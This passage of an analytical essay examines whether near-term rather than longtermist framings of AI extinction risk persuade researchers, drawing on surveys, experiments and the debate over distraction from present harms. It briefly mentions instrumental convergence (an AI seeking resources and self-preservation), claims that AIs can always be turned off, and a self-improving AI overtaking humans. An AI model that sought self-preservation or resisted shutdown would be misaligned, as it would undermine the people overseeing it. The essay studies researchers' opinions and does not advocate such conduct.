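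One passage was from an essay by Russell on the difficulty of giving machines the right goals. Another was from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, computer scientist Bill Joy's warning about several new technologies. A third was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of what AI might do within a few years. The remaining group read a magazine article about preventing the misuse of AI, which served as a control because it doesn't discuss existential risk.

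Readers became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the control article had much the same effect as the warnings. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result gives little reason to hope that a better-chosen page or two will convince sceptics.

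Field had a language model extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interview transcripts, then reworded the most common ones to produce the nine statements. They include claims that human-level AI is too far away to worry about, that AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and that people can always turn them off. None mentions Pascal, tiny probabilities or future generations. This is further evidence that few ordinary researchers had the Pascalian objection in mind, although the model may have missed an objection that only two or three people raised.

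| Statement | Share who agreed before reading |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
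| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

More than three-quarters of the researchers wanted their colleagues to be concerned about catastrophe, although over two-fifths thought people exaggerated the danger. Someone who holds both views doesn't need a new argument for taking safety seriously, and would probably respond better to evidence about how large the danger is.

Field suggests that sceptics may not know the subject. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that an AI will tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation because they help with almost any final goal. People who knew the term well were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in respondents' answers.

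Some participants also wrote criticisms of the passages. One complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others objected to predicting the arrival of human-level AI by extending a line on a graph. Leaving out future generations would not have given these participants the better evidence they wanted.

A direct test would not be very difficult. Suppose that the near-term version of an argument persuades 60% of researchers and the longtermist version 50%. A study would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At Field's response rate, that would mean contacting about 8,000 researchers, fewer than half as many as AI Impacts contacted in 2023.

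### Progress, warnings and failures

Researchers who have publicly explained a change of mind usually cite progress in AI. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio told a US Senate committee that July that he and others had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it might take only a few years or a couple of decades. Neither said he had changed his mind because of an argument that left out future generations.

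Bengio's current argument is nonetheless about the near term, and it can alarm readers who care nothing about the far future. As Obsolete summarises it, human-level AI might improve itself until it amounted to a new and more intelligent species, and humans have already driven hundreds of other species extinct, largely by accident.

AI Impacts' surveys give a rough measure of how far such warnings spread. ChatGPT, Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement all came between the 2022 survey and the one in October 2023. The year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the share who wanted more priority for safety research rose only from 69% to 70%. The later survey covered more conferences, so the samples differ. But if the new framing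 or the famous converts had won over large numbers of researchers within those months, the change would probably show up in these results.

The new forecasts may have changed what people did more than what they believed about the risk. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 5% has more reason to act if she expects dangerous systems to arrive during her career than after she retires.

The effect of the warnings is also hard to separate from that of the progress that prompted them. A doctoral student who began to worry in 2023 had probably used ChatGPT and heard about Hinton in the same few months. Who gives the warning probably matters, since participants in Gates and Burns's study wanted to hear from AI researchers and Field's respondents reacted best to Russell. Not everyone likes this. Cho, for one, has complained about "hero scientists".

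Evidence has changed critics' views most clearly when real systems have failed. By September 2023, Richards and two of his co-authors were focusing less on Pascal's mugging than on the lack of evidence for the probabilities, which also became Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection. Critics who ask for evidence can respond when some arrives, as Kapoor and Narayanan did after the incidents of 2026. They still don't accept the forecasts of extinction, but the incidents shifted their views more than any reported change of framing has shifted anyone's.

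In the late 2026 poll, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. The poll came after these incidents and three more years of rapid progress, so it can't show how much the choice of argument influenced researchers, if at all.

### The charge of distraction

Leaving out the far future did not satisfy the critics who think that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter warns about losing control of civilisation, but it makes no calculation based on the number of future people. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied within days that the hypothetical risks it described were the focus of "a dangerous ideology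 called longtermism" that ignores the harm AI does today.

Critics had some reason to bring up longtermism, since longtermist donors had paid for much of the work on AI risk. But if critics judge an argument by who funds or promotes it, removing the premise about the far future won't do much to persuade them. Those who think extinction gets too much attention will also still object, even if the argument counts only people alive today.

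In December 2023 Erich Grunewald examined whether concern about extinction crowds out other concerns, in *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*. He looked at new policies, such as President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which dealt with discrimination and workers' rights as well as with dangerous models. He also looked at internet searches, the social media followings of people who campaign on present harms, the money raised by organisations that work on them, and whether concern about one environmental problem had drawn attention away from others. Grunewald found some reason to think that attention to extinction had not reduced attention to present harms, but considered none of this evidence conclusive on its own. Interest in every kind of AI risk was rising at the time, and present harms might have received even more attention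 if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi avoided that problem by running three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, which they report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

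This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, that people who start to worry about extinction stop caring about biased software. But the participants were members of the public, not machine learning researchers, and they could worry about both problems without giving anything up. Richards and Pineau were worried about competition for limited political and public attention. An experiment on legislators' time or research grants would test their claim better.

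Bengio writes that severe threats to democracy and human rights deserve much more attention than they get. He adds that extinction risks need special attention, even though experts disagree about how likely they are, "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". On that view, researchers have to establish that the probability is small, and a critic who is confident that the danger is negligible could support the same work to prove it.

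### Barak's later work

A researcher can reject longtermism and still work on the risks from AI, as Barak has. In November 2022, six months after *Why I am not a longtermist*, he and the computer scientist Ben Edelman published an essay arguing that AI would change the world but would not take it over by out-planning humans. In 2024 he joined OpenAI while keeping his post at Harvard. That December he and others published a paper on "deliberative alignment", in which developers teach a model the text of their safety rules and train it to reason about them before it answers.

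In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, a blog post from January 2025, Barak argues that safety will not solve itself and that people can't simply leave it to an AI acting as a scientist. He thinks it matters more that AI systems robustly comply with reasonable rules than that they love humanity. He had hardly become a pessimist, though, since he also thinks humanity could survive a superintelligence that didn't share its aims.

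His 2022 post already favoured work on near-term risks and on problems with quickly verifiable solutions, so he is not an example of a researcher whom the near-term framing won over. His work at OpenAI closely fits what he recommended, because researchers can test within weeks whether a model follows its safety rules when a user tries to trick it.
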